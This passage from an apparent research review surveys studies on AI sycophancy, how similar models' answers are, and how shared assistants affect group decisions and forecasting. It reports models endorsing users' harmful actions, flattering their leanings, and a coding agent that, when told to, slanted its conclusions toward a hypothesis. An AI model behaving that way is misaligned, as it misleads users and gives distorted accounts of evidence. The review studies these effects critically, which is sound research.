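Models can also differ because they have learned different facts. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compared how the American ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese DeepSeek R1 forecast the share prices and earnings of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, about six months ahead. ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, or about 12.5% of the average share price. Its errors were 12% larger for share prices and 68% larger for earnings per share.

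The most likely reason is that ChatGPT had learned from less Chinese news. It was most optimistic about companies whose bad news had received little American coverage, and relatively pessimistic about companies whose good news American sources had missed. The gap was smaller for Chinese companies also listed in the United States, and it disappeared when Cao and colleagues gave both models summaries of two years of Chinese news. The models did not differ significantly on American companies, or on invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, which suggests that ChatGPT was not just reacting to the names.

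A second model can therefore be useful if it has information that the first lacks. But these two models stopped disagreeing once they had the same news, which filled a gap in ChatGPT's information. If an institution instead gives two assistants the same incomplete documents, it may lose the benefit of having two. If half the inspectorate's committee had consulted ChatGPT and the other half DeepSeek, both models would still have been given a briefing note that left out why recorded complaints had fallen.

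## Experiments on individuals who consult an agreeable assistant

Similar answers matter to an institution only if people act on them. Experiments on people who consult an AI model seem to conflict, largely because they compared different things. Agreeable answers made people more confident that they were right in a quarrel, and consulting ChatGPT made managers' forecasts worse. But a measurably sycophantic assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together and made their answers slightly more accurate.

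### Surer of being in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how readily 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They used three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for everyday advice. People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 points higher.
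- 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone described a conflict and readers voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed 47% of them.

The paper's best-known figure, that models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of these three gaps in percentage points. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins asked whether that was all right. The top-rated human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

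The size of the gap depends partly on the researchers' decision to leave out replies that took no clear side, which for a typical model left only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies in the calculation. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the human answers came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional columnists. These answers may be blunter than a typical colleague's. The human rate for the Reddit conflicts is zero by design, because the researchers chose posts in which voters had condemned the writer. A model that was lenient towards everyone would also look sycophantic on this test, although the result held when the researchers used other human judges.

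They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit voters had blamed the person who posted about it. Participants read an AI reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either took their side or did not. The agreeable model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

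The table gives the difference that the agreeable replies made, compared with the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

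People who had received agreeable replies were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in their message to the other person (half did, compared with three-quarters of those who had received critical replies). This may be partly because the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Two of the findings suggest that labelling replies as AI-written or changing their tone may not solve the problem for an institution. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A machine-like tone didn't reduce the effect either. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often described the agreeable models as "objective" or "fair".

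The experiments had no neutral group, however. In the live chat, people who had talked to the critical model rated how right they were at about 4.2 out of 7, and those who had talked to the agreeable one at about 5.2. If people would have given themselves 5.2 without any AI, the critical model lowered their ratings and the agreeable one had no effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap, and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. So the experiments show that an agreeable assistant leaves people surer of themselves than a critical one does, but not that it leaves them surer than if they had consulted no assistant.

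### Managers forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia, which could later be checked against the actual price. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others talked to colleagues. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

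The accuracy result is weaker evidence than 300 participants would normally provide. They all forecast the same share price over the same month, so the experiment in effect tested accuracy only once. If Nvidia had surged that month, the same optimism would have made the ChatGPT group's forecasts the more accurate ones. The shift towards optimism is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the price did next.

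Something other than sycophancy may explain that shift. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the model's reliance on past trends, people's deference to it as an authority, and its lack of the emotional caution that makes a person hesitate. A separate study supports the point about trends. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for each of 1,283 sets of ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank the shares in each set by how well they would do the following week. The model gave the most weight to the latest returns and favoured shares that had just risen. In these data, such shares tended to fall back, so the shares it ranked higher tended to do worse.

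In another test, Chen and colleagues gave the model ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 cases from 1926 to 2023. The average past return was 1.38% a month and the average return that followed was 1.12%, but the model's average forecast was 2.0%. The researchers also asked for a range that should contain the true return 80% of the time, but the model's ranges contained it only 69% of the time. Returns were above the range in 19% of cases and below it in 11%, so although the model's forecasts were too high on average, it also underestimated the chance of a very large gain.

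Better instructions only partly helped. Telling the model to reason step by step or to avoid known biases did not remove the tendency, and the most successful wording reduced it by about 30%. A different model would probably not have helped much either. When Chen and colleagues asked for forecasts of the whole American market, GPT-4o's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

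These are older models, and Chen and colleagues asked for bare numbers from anonymous data, whereas the managers could discuss a famous company. Over-extrapolation is therefore only a possible explanation for the Nvidia result. If it is right, the harm came from the assistant's own view and not from its agreeableness. An assistant that never flattered anyone would then still harm an investment committee, by pushing all its members towards whatever had recently gone up. People also extrapolate from recent returns without an assistant, but in this experiment talking to colleagues made the managers more cautious.

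### Thirty decisions, with and without an assistant

Conlon and Schwardmann included the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked, a condition in which people decided without any AI. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom completed ten tasks out of a set of thirty. Each task went as follows:

1. The participant read about a decision and answered two questions to check that they had understood it.
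2. They said which way they were leaning.
3. They then either went straight to the decision or first chatted for up to four minutes with an assistant. Some chats used an ordinary assistant, and others used one with an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".
4. They made their decision, rated how certain they were, and guessed what other participants had chosen.

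Every participant went through all three conditions in random order, with different tasks in each. The tasks included splitting $1,000 between savings and a share fund, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Most involved real money. Conlon and Schwardmann took all the tasks from earlier research, so they couldn't pick ones that would favour a particular result.

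The chat began with a ready-made message that stated the person's leaning, and participants sent it unchanged in 86% of chats. The ordinary assistant was therefore nearly always told the person's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported that side. The table shows how each assistant changed people's decisions compared with no AI. Apart from the first row, the figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

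| | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments on the person's side | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Size of error, on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty, on tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, on the other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Without AI, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary assistant closed about a fifth of that gap, and people on both sides moved by similar amounts. The more sycophantic assistant removed nearly all of this convergence but didn't push people further apart than without AI.

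The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but it was clear in only ten, even by a lenient statistical standard. By the same standard, people diverged on one task, deciding what to pay for two bags of coffee. Part of the overall convergence may also be an artifact of three tasks in which people could only choose yes or no, so someone already leaning towards yes could move only one way. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices for those three tasks, the convergence shrank to about 0.14.

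Even so, most of the specialist researchers surveyed had expected the opposite, and only 10% had predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. They were asked about sycophancy just before making this prediction, which may have made them more pessimistic.

One published conversation illustrates how an assistant that mostly takes people's side can still change their minds. A participant was deciding how many dull counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each, and leaning towards many. The assistant agreed that this would earn more. It also worked out that 20 jobs would take 20 to 40 minutes for $5, warned that they could feel longer than expected, and suggested a number the participant could be sure of finishing. The participant settled on ten.

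The wider data fit this example. People converged more when the assistant raised more opposing arguments, stated more facts, or mentioned a number close to the correct answer. The length of the chat and the number of questions the assistant asked made no difference. The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattering language did.

People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, by 0.26 compared with 0.10. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that experienced users expect flattery and allow for it, as in their model of discounting. It could equally mean that frequent users trust AI more and follow it more readily. These comparisons within the experiment are correlational, so they can't show which explanation is right.

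### How agreeable current models are

The experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and newer models could be more sycophantic. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. These models, the latest from September 2026, included GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but nearly three-quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and none was nearly as one-sided as the version with the extra instruction. There has been no significant trend since 2024. Changing the level of reasoning effort in three models changed their results by only a few percentage points.

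This measure covers only the first reply to a short message. About a quarter of the replies contained no argument that the rating system detected, and the researchers counted those as evenly balanced, which would make models look more alike and less one-sided. An assistant that has read a director's memo might also behave differently.

Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy differently, by counting how often a model abandons a correct answer as the user's objections escalate from simple disagreement to a citation. Other tests count how often the model repeats the user's opinion, or how often it goes too far to protect the user's self-image. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For a committee weighing a plan, the balance of arguments is probably the most useful measure, since a politely worded memo can still list every objection.

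Recent work has also improved the methods. A model may change its answer when merely asked again, so counting changed answers can exaggerate the effect of pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which covers eleven models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, therefore pairs each test with a control that differs only in the user's line. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares a model's verdicts on the same conflict told from opposite sides, which helps to distinguish siding with the user from general leniency. It put 1,000 identical prompts to four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through both the public chat website and the API, which developers use to build their own tools. An institution that builds its own assistant usually relies on the API, so results from the public website may not apply.

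### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments by Cheng, Parra-Moyano, Conlon and their colleagues differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

| | Comparison | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A critical AI | Judging one's own part in a conflict | People felt more in the right |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Talking to colleagues, and people's own earlier forecasts | Forecasting one share price | More optimism, less accuracy |
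| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | Thirty varied decisions | Convergence, more accuracy, more certainty |

Much of the difference between Cheng's result and Conlon and Schwardmann's comes from the comparison group. Both found that a more agreeable model leaves people closer to their starting view than a less agreeable one. Only Conlon and Schwardmann could also compare an ordinary assistant with no assistant, and they found that the ordinary assistant moved people away from their starting view. Their more sycophantic assistant produced something like Cheng's result. Compared with no AI, it made people with opposite leanings surer that their own side was right, by 0.12 standard deviations, though their choices moved no further apart. The ordinary assistant did not have this effect.

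The subject probably matters too. People have more at stake in believing that they behaved well towards a friend than in the right number of counting jobs. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity is involved. They cite earlier work in which standard models had no effect on views about four divisive political issues, but models instructed to be sycophantic sometimes did. An official defending a policy they designed may be closer to Cheng's participants than to someone estimating a stranger's tax bill.

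Accuracy rose in one experiment and fell in another, most likely because they asked different types of question. Conlon and Schwardmann could measure errors only on the seven tasks with a correct answer. Most of these called for a calculation, such as working out tax from a table of rates or combining two reports of different reliability, and a language model can help a lot with that. Nobody can calculate next month's Nvidia price, and many policy and investment decisions are more like predicting that price than working out tax. The gain in accuracy is good evidence that an assistant helps with the parts of a decision that have a checkable answer, but poor evidence about the rest.

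The experiments also seem to conflict on whether people want sycophancy. Cheng's participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and said they were more likely to use the assistant again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. This is probably because people dislike criticism but gain nothing from extra praise once an assistant already agrees with them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) is consistent with this, as its participants rated an objective assistant as less respectful than an ordinary one but rated the ordinary one about the same as two sycophantic versions.

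In that study, people's confidence also rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale after a discussion with the AI, with no significant difference between the objective and sycophantic versions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, certainty rose with both assistants. Much of the extra confidence may therefore come from talking the question through, or from hearing any reasons at all. If so, an institution's staff would still become more confident with a less flattering assistant.

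### Convergence can hide a shared mistake

Conlon and Schwardmann's result eases a common worry that agreeable AI will act as a private echo chamber, pushing each user further in the direction they already favoured, at least for short conversations about everyday economic choices. It is much less reassuring about groupthink, where the danger is that people agree too easily. If an assistant closes a fifth of the gap between opposing members before they meet, less disagreement remains to prompt them to re-examine a decision.

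Whether that is harmful depends on where people converge. Suppose six analysts estimate the cost of a project that will turn out to be £100 million. On their own they say 70, 80, 90, 110, 120 and 130. Each then consults an assistant whose own estimate is 110, and moves halfway towards it:

| | Estimates (£ million) | Average individual error | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70, 80, 90, 110, 120, 130 | 20 | 100 |
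| After the assistant | 90, 95, 100, 110, 115, 120 | 10 | 105 |

Nobody's estimate has got worse, and the average individual error has halved. But the group's average, which was exactly right, is now £5 million too high because the individual errors no longer cancel out. An experiment that scored each analyst separately would record only the improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann scored participants individually, so the gain in accuracy they found doesn't show whether the average of several participants' answers also improved.

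The gain still matters, because real analysts' errors rarely cancel so neatly. If all six had read the same misleading note and their estimates centred on 130, the same assistant would have brought the group's average down to 120. When an assistant has information that the staff lack, their views converge because they are learning, and an institution that prevented this to keep a variety of opinions would also keep its errors. Convergence is therefore most worrying on questions where the assistant has no such advantage, as with the Nvidia forecast, or where staff would otherwise have had varied and useful views.

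Conlon and Schwardmann's assistant also had information only about each person's own leaning. The experiment therefore did not test a situation like the invented health inspectorate, where sycophancy towards the director could have increased convergence instead of reducing it.

After talking to the ordinary assistant, participants with opposite leanings also made more similar guesses about what other participants had chosen. They seem to have treated the assistant's remarks as a clue to what everyone else thought. In a committee, that could make members expect agreement before anyone had spoken, and someone who expects to be alone in objecting may be less likely to object. But these participants never met, and had no colleagues whose doubts might have changed their minds back.

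## Experiments on groups whose members use the same model

In most experiments on groups and AI, people work alone on the same task, some with a model and some without. The researchers then pool each set of answers and measure how much they vary. This design can show that a shared model narrows the range of options an institution has to choose from, but not what happens when the members meet and choose.

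### Better ideas, but more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) published the best-known early result. Writers who could get story ideas from a language model wrote better stories, judged individually, than people who wrote without AI, but their stories were also more alike.

Brainstorming experiments showed a similar trade-off. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which people thought of gifts, toys and new uses for household items. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with someone else's, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. No ideas overlapped in the group without AI. Nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to Axios' *Study* (2025). The toy task was the most striking example, though,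 and the experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) looked at which kind of help causes the loss. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone. Others first received five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, adapt or ignore. A third group wrote their own metaphors and then received help only with explaining them. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the rest of its pool.

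| | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became clearly less varied only when the AI supplied the ideas. When it helped with explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before, but the explanations became more alike. AI-suggested metaphors also got higher ratings for aptness. They gained in novelty too, mostly among the weaker metaphors.

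Dong and Yakura argue that spreading users across providers would not restore the lost variety, but they did not test this, since everyone who had AI help used GPT-4o. They base the argument partly on Jiang and colleagues' measurements of similarity between models, and partly on a simulation in which three models each impersonated the writers. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human one, but each came from a single model, so the simulation doesn't show how varied a pool from several models would be.

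Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) did test a mixture of models in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, though without human users. They asked models for new products that students could buy for under $50, and scored each pool of 100 ideas for variety. Human ideas scored 0.773. A pool drawn equally from four companies' models scored 0.763, not significantly lower. But the best of those four models scored 0.756 alone, while the original GPT-4 scored only 0.585. Choosing a more varied model therefore increased variety much more than mixing models did.

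They also found, more worryingly for an institution, that GPT-4o's ideas were much less varied when it produced each one in a separate session instead of many in one session. This is presumably because a model can avoid repeating ideas it has already listed in the same conversation. Six colleagues who each ask for one idea can therefore expect less variety than one colleague who asks for six.

Gilbert and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 people example ideas before they wrote their own. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, but individual ideas were no more creative. The comparison group saw ideas from earlier participants, which people can also copy. A model may therefore add variety to a group whose members already borrow heavily from each other.

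### Teams that choose among their ideas

A wide range of ideas is useful only if the group picks well from it. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed 148 teams of three students as each team designed a product combining two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. The teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 selecting and developing them, and 10 reviewing. Every team with AI used the same model, DeepSeek V3.2. The model could read the team's chat, but only the member who asked a question saw the answer.

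The researchers randomised when the assistant was available, and experts who did not know the conditions rated the designs:

| When the team had the assistant | Average creativity rating |
|---|---|
| Never | 4.39 |
| While searching | 4.88 |
| While selecting | 4.52 |
| Throughout | 4.87 |

Sharing a model did not harm these teams overall, and it helped those that had it early. Teams with early access wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own on average, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI. But the assistant gave them about 20 ideas in all to choose from, most of which they discarded.

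Teams that got the AI late did not clearly do better than teams without it. They used the assistant to restart the search, and members more often copied its late suggestions into the final design almost word for word without anyone mentioning them in the chat. This resembles a hidden profile, because one member had material that the others never examined.

The result is encouraging for tasks where a group benefits from more options and can discard the bad ones. It is less informative about committees that approve or reject a single plan, where the main danger is a flaw that nobody notices.

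### Whether people make the same mistakes

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes directly. In two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. The experiments used a predictive AI system, not a chat assistant, and the first randomised whether participants had it while training, while diagnosing, both or neither.

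AI help during training made the novices more accurate, even when they later worked without it. But they had more mistakes in common than novices who had help only while diagnosing, so combining their judgements helped less. In the second experiment, AI help with earlier cases improved the novices' later unaided work and reduced their shared mistakes.

So using the same AI does not always make people's errors more alike. The results also suggest that an institution should worry about how it trains new staff, because people can carry a shared way of seeing a problem into meetings where nobody consults the AI.

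### Twenty analyses of the same data

A policy team might instead hand the whole analysis to AI. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, two systems that write and run their own code. They ran each system 20 times on whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of researchers had already studied. Every run started with the same data, hypothesis and instructions, and with no memory of the other runs.

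The table compares the runs with 20 of the human teams chosen at random, except for the last row, which covers 72 teams.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Typical overlap in method between two models (1 = identical) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Included Eastern European countries | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Estimates that could not rule out zero effect | 59% | 77% | 61% |
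| Concluded that the data supported the hypothesis | 11% | 10% | 15% |

The agents mostly reached the same conclusion as the researchers, and Claude Code's methods were about as varied as theirs. Alizadeh and colleagues judge that Codex also matched human variety, but the models in its analyses overlapped much more with one another. Both agents varied less than the human teams in their choice of countries, which had been a major source of disagreement between those teams. If an agent's usual choice were a mistake, running it another 20 times would mostly repeat the mistake.

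The researchers then tried to bias the agents by telling each one that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis. This barely changed the agents' estimates, and any change in their conclusions was small enough to be due to chance. The result is evidence against the fear that an analysis will shift toward its sponsor's beliefs.

An explicit instruction to choose the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis had a much larger effect on one agent, Claude Code, which went from supporting the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs to supporting it in 18. Codex went from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but in most of these runs it left out any rule for what would count as support, which made it easier to conclude that the hypothesis was supported.

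Few institutions would give such a blatant instruction, but a department's shared context might contain a milder one, such as a template asking for evidence that a policy works. That alone could lead many separate reports to agree. A reader who saw only their conclusions would mistake the reports for replications, though comparing the estimates would reveal the problem.

### Explanations that discourage people from objecting

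A shared mistake does less damage if people overrule it. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which a written rationale from the AI made people less likely to do so. In the original study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations with no AI, with AI recommendations alone, or with recommendations and reasons. According to an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, the innovations were entries in a global health competition, and the AI was GPT-4.

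According to De Freitas and colleagues, evaluators who saw a rationale followed the AI more often, especially when it recommended rejection, but they were no better at telling its good advice from its bad. These evaluators examined the entries less closely and were less likely to overrule the AI even when doing so would have improved the decision. The effect was strongest in borderline cases. Compared with no AI, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale.

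In their abstract, Lane and colleagues describe the downside more cautiously, writing that explanations "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions". Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that asking an assistant to explain itself will keep people alert. Chat assistants usually give reasons even when nobody asks.

The evaluators made their decisions individually, but a persuasive rationale could also make a panel less likely to catch a mistake. Suppose three people receive the same wrong recommendation, and the panel overrules it if at least two of them object. If each independently objects half the time, the panel catches the mistake half the time. If a persuasive rationale cuts each person's chance of objecting to 30%, the panel catches it only about 22% of the time.

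### Where sharing one agent works better

Some group tasks depend more on coordinated actions than on independent opinions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving every user with a team of agents, one per user. The users were simulated and shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar.

The single agent did better in all four settings. The table shows three of them, using Claude Opus 5.

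| Task | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Value of work completed on a shared computing budget | 64% of the best possible | 30% |
| Value of software changes finished before a deadline | 92% of the best possible | 81% |
| Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked, when facts arrived over several calls | 85% | 70% |

In the fourth setting, which involved group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a user's specific request about twice as often.

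Separate agents often failed because none of them took charge. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, Opus 5's team failed to book some patients in time when their details arrived over several calls. For 80% of those patients, at least one agent had every relevant fact.

This is an advantage for a shared agent, but it isn't evidence against using a variety of models, because the separate agents were copies of the same model as the single one. The two setups differed in whether one agent could see everyone's requests and act on them. Better instructions could also fix the problem. Three added rules raised the Opus 5 clinic team's success across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

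Giving everyone the same advice can even make coordination worse. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services with limited capacity, and all saw the same evidence that service A was working. Choosing A was sensible for each agent given that evidence, but when all nine chose it, they completed fewer jobs than if each had chosen partly at random, which would have spread them across both services.

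The invented health inspectorate would face both kinds of task. If six inspectors separately ask which care home is most at risk, they may all visit the same one. An assistant with access to everyone's diary can send them to six different homes. But if it ranks the homes by recorded complaints, it will steer all six away from homes where nobody records complaints. Coordinating them this way prevents the clash, but it also removes the chance that an inspector working from a different list would discover the error.

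### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned groups to share one assistant or use different ones and then measured how good their joint decisions were.

Several trials come close to testing how sharing a model affects a group. Huang and colleagues measured what real teams produced, but all their teams with AI used the same model. Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, compared a shared AI partner with personal ones for ten pairs of student programmers. People relied least on AI-written code when they shared the AI, partly because their partner could see how they used it. This may be a benefit of sharing, but the study was very small and concerned learning. Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups a task with a known best answer, but the AI was a facilitator and had no significant effect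 on their decisions. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) treats as an open question whether a team can keep judging its work together when members consult AI in private.

The missing trial would need many participants. If groups whose members used different assistants chose correctly 80% of the time and groups with a shared assistant did so 70% of the time, reliably detecting the difference would take about 290 groups in each condition, assuming one decision per group. With three people per group, that is more than 1,700 people before adding a condition without AI.

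A good trial would also need many different questions to avoid the weakness of the Nvidia forecasting experiment, because on any given question a shared assistant is mostly either right for every group or wrong for every group. The trial would include questions the assistant usually gets wrong and would record members' private views before they consulted it, so that researchers could see whether a group had lost a correct answer that one of its members already held.

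## Evidence from forecasting sites, government, finance and safety work

Hundreds of millions of people consult AI models outside experiments, and a few public websites hold records of people's work from before and after that began. The best records come from forecasting and coding sites. Government and finance have so far produced mostly warnings. AI laboratories have published two useful pieces of evidence, one about a release that OpenAI regretted within days and the other about how well models choose between research proposals.

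### Three models and 568 forecasts

Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Its questions eventually get a definite answer, so it is a good place to look for shared mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 of its yes-or-no questions, all settled between 2019 and 2025. For each question, the models read some background and gave a single probability without explaining it.

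Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a 70% forecast for something that never happened has an error of +0.7. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of advisers, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro puts the figure at 1.3 and describes the models as a single oracle with some noise.

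That correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Errors on yes-or-no questions can be highly correlated simply because the events were hard to predict. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and each tosses their own coin, answering 40% for heads and 60% for tails. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, because both forecasts are far too low whenever an event happens and far too high whenever it doesn't. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but those come from earlier research, not from Metaculus's own forecasters.

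The models' shared bias is better evidence of a shared flaw. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and bad luck alone would be unlikely to produce such lopsided errors over 568 questions.

The models were also much less accurate than the people on the site. Spiro compared them using the Brier score, which is the average squared error. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084, and the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Even those scores may overstate the models' forecasting ability, because their training data could have included some of the outcomes. Spiro therefore removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. On the rest, the models scored between 0.212 and 0.248, and the worst two were only slightly better than always forecasting 50%.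 This may overcorrect, because it also removes questions that were easy to forecast without knowing the outcome.

### Whether the crowd moved towards the models

Correlated models do no harm to a crowd that ignores them. To see whether people had absorbed the models' views, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023, and fitted this equation:

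change in the crowd's forecast = constant + a × (outcome − old forecast) + b × (models' forecast − old forecast)

Here a measures how far the crowd moved towards the truth, and b measures any extra pull towards the models. Both terms are needed because people and models can reach the same view by following the same news. The crowd's forecasts tended to move in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But once Spiro allowed for movement towards the truth, b was only 0.023 and could easily have been zero. If the models were 20 points above the crowd, this b would have pulled the crowd up by about half a point. The plausible range runs from half a point away from the models to one and a half points towards them.

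This is weak evidence that people resist the models' influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would detect it reliably, but the paper's figures imply closer to 1,300. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the site combines their forecasts by taking a median that gives recent ones more weight, so a minority who copied a chatbot would hardly shift it.

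The timing is a worse problem, because none of the three models in the test existed in February 2023. ChatGPT was two months old, and OpenAI released GPT-4o 15 months later. The study therefore looks for a shift towards the forecasts of models that nobody could have consulted, on the assumption that the first version of ChatGPT would have given similar forecasts.

Spiro also compared the errors of people and models by topic. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated most on roughly the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, the average error was +0.250 for the crowd and +0.249 for the models. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT, but the later figures come from only 60 questions, eight of them about technology, and chance could easily have produced the change.

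Spiro concludes that the models had learned biases people already held. If so, the harm from a shared assistant is harder to observe. Staff who already overestimate a plan's chances will make the same decision after consulting an assistant that makes the same error, but with less doubt. Comparing decisions from before and after the assistant was introduced would therefore not reveal the harm.

### Forecasting bots in 2026

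AI forecasters have improved a great deal since the models in Spiro's study. Metaculus runs a regular contest between professional forecasters and bots, which are programs built around AI models. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a separate comparison with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

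In the committee of nine, sharing an assistant did harm because the assistant was less accurate than the majority it replaced. Few committees forecast as well as a team of professionals, so on questions like these, many would now become more accurate by copying a good bot. Their members would still all be wrong when the bot was wrong, and would be tempted to count their agreement as confirmation. An office assistant also often has information about which answer a director would like, which a contest bot never has.

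Skilled people still have something to add. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Two teams can also tie while making different mistakes. If professionals and bots err on different questions, their combined forecasts could beat either team's, and an institution would lose that benefit if its best forecasters deferred to the bot.

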